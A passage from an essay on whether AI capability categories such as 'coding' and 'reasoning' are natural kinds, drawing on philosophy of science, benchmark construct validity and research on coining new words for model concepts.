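Forecasters care more about what models will become than about what they have in common now. In *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, Serpico and Guala (2025) base their whole account of kinds on how things develop, arguing that members of a kind share a path through time that began at a fork and is now hard to leave. They use the biologist Conrad Waddington's picture of a ball rolling down a hillside of branching valleys, where a small push won't move the ball out of a valley it has entered. Two balls on either side of a fork can be closer together than two balls in the same valley, but the pair separated by the fork will end up further apart.

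One of Serpico and Guala's examples is the growth of agrarian states. At first, a growing population produces an increasing surplus of food and wealth, which helps fund further growth. Later, the government and the elite expand, the population approaches the limit of what the land can support, and the surplus begins to shrink. States at this stage may look much alike, but some collapse, some go through generations of fighting within the elite, and some conquer their neighbours and become empires. In cancer, another of their examples, the cells of one tumour can differ greatly, yet they tend to stay on a cancerous path even after the original trigger no longer matters. Serpico and Guala regard a property cluster as a snapshot of such a process, which can be misleading even when it is accurate.

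Two models could each score 60% on a coding benchmark but be on different training paths. One developer might have trained its model to imitate short solutions and seen the score stop rising, while the other has only just begun reinforcement learning on whole projects. A customer who needs a model today can treat the two as equals, but a forecaster should not. The training path may also affect a model's final abilities. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on maths and science one after the other, its final science score depended a good deal on which subject came first.

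However, the account assumes that going back is difficult. Serpico and Guala say that whales can't return to being fish, however fish-like they become. An AI developer can save a copy of a model before the fork and start again from there, so the account fits individual models poorly. It may fit companies better, because a firm that has hired staff, bought training environments and built products for coding agents would find it expensive to change direction. Serpico and Guala also accept that investigators often can't tell that a fork has occurred until the paths have clearly separated, so their approach may be better at explaining why a category lasted than at predicting whether one will.

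### Who else could use it?

Franklin-Hall accepts that natural kinds depend partly on us, but requires them to do more than serve our purposes. Otherwise, people whose only purpose was to pick out three ceiling fans and a particular geranium would make those four objects a natural kind. A natural kind has to serve actual inquirers and also most "neighboring agents", whose interests and mental abilities differ somewhat from theirs. Only the aim of understanding things counts, so a marketing department's wish for an impressive label would not.

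The category "neuron" meets this standard. Neurons help to explain many things that snails and seals do, so scientists with quite different questions would still need the category. Franklin-Hall compares such categories to a bottleneck because they serve many purposes. A category that serves one group of inquirers but not neighbouring groups is only "neutral".

One could apply this to coding by asking what different people want to predict. A software company wants to know which models write patches its programmers will accept, a security researcher which models can find flaws in other people's programs, and an economist which jobs will change. Coding would be a good candidate for a natural kind if one coding score helped all three about equally. If each needed a different score, the category would look more like a convenience for companies that sell coding tools.

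A narrower category, such as checking one's own work, might do better. It could help explain success in debugging, proofs and planning, so people studying any of these might want a category for it. In the puzzle experiment by Maniparambil and colleagues, the model checked its work more often after training and also solved more olympiad problems. This result comes from only one small model, but it suggests that the most widely useful categories may not be the ones in product announcements.

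Franklin-Hall is an anti-realist about natural kinds, whereas Serpico and Guala are realists. But Serpico and Guala say the two accounts have similar implications, because the world's structure strongly influences which categories people form, so people with similar interests arrive at similar ones. Evaluators can check how widely useful a category is without settling the question of realism.

### Keep, split or replace

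When a category works for now but depends on what developers are doing, evaluators can keep it and state the date and the kind of training it applies to. They could say, for example, that among models released in 2026 and trained on tasks that tests can grade, those good at fixing bugs were good at coding. Readers could then see when the evidence is from and what would make it out of date. A new training method would be a reason to check the correlation again, even if only three months had passed.

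Splitting a category makes more sense when its parts respond to different causes. According to Laimann, distinguishing sex from gender helped researchers study social causes they had overlooked. Similarly, evaluators could report whether a model's code passes tests separately from whether maintainers would accept it. But each split has a drawback. At the extreme, fifty categories with one test each would predict almost nothing, even though they would describe the past scores perfectly.

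In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) proposes a way to test whether a category's name is justified. The idea comes from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who argued in 1955 that a term such as "reasoning" gets its meaning from its relations to other abilities and to things people can observe. They called this set of relations a nomological network.

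Evaluators would first write down the network. For reasoning, it would list the tasks that belong to the category, such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, and the other abilities that should or should not accompany it. They would then build a benchmark for each task and check that its questions represent the task and were not in the models' training data. Two independent benchmarks for the same task should agree, and any practical predictions people make from the scores, such as success at filling in tax forms, should be accurate.

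The evaluators then combine the task scores into a reasoning score and compare it with scores for other abilities. In Freiesleben's example, which uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, they expect reasoning to correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. If the results differ, they revise the benchmarks or the network and try again.

This would be clearly better than naming a benchmark first and deciding later what it measures. But the prediction about emotional intelligence would almost certainly fail if the evaluators mixed weak and strong models, because stronger models score higher on nearly every test. The evaluators would need to say in advance which models the prediction covers.

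When a prediction fails, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since researchers are still learning how to design them. That is sensible, but it could also protect a bad category from being rejected. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the common-sense test HellaSwag correlated poorly with the other reasoning tests. Someone could remove it, then remove the next test that failed, until the category was perfectly consistent but contained only mathematics. Researchers could change the network instead, but as Freiesleben recognises, that changes what "reasoning" means, so each version of the network should have a date too.

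Freiesleben chose this approach partly because it does not require showing that reasoning exists inside a model. By the psychologist Denny Borsboom's stricter standard, a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Researchers who examine the insides of language models have found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition, but not yet a convincing one for anything as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben argues that if the scores fit the network, people have some justification for using the word "reasoning".

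That may be enough for a category that is only claimed to hold at a particular date, but it does not solve Laimann's problem, because even scores that fit the network perfectly could stop fitting it when developers change what they train for. Evaluators could guard against this by adding predictions about training to the network. For example, they might predict that a model trained only on deduction will also get better at planning.

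Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, would go further and invent new words. They think that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that using human words makes researchers more likely to see human abilities in models. In 2017, for example, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that it probably doesn't respond to quite what people mean by sentiment.

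A good new word must be neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific to be useful, and "thing" tells a listener very little. Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that people can always use a longer description instead of a new word. They reply that a short word is easier to combine with others. For example, it would be hard to talk about houseboats if we had to describe a house every time.

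In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea by adding new words to a small Google model and training only the numbers that represent each word. One word stood for single-sentence answers. Across seven such concepts, using the new word produced an average of 92% of the intended change in the model's answers.

When the researchers asked the model for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, it suggested "lack", among other words. That seemed wrong, but asking the same model for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from a larger Google model, which had never been given the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. So models can respond to an ordinary English word in ways people would not expect, which supports the worry about human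 vocabulary. But all seven concepts in the experiment were styles of answering, such as flattery or brevity, so it does not show that a new word for an ability would predict performance better than "coding" does.

People who hear that a model can reason tend to assume that it has the other strengths of a person who reasons well. Freiesleben wants to start from human psychology so that tests match what people will assume, while Hewitt and colleagues want to avoid the human word so that people won't make that assumption. Freiesleben's approach seems better for public claims, because companies will keep saying "reasoning" whatever researchers prefer. A new word seems better when a researcher finds abilities that occur together in models but have no obvious counterpart in people.

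A new word for a capability would have to pass the same tests as an old one, and developers would be able to shape the category it named too. If that category predicted success at valuable work, someone would probably build a benchmark for it, and vendors would start selling practice tasks.
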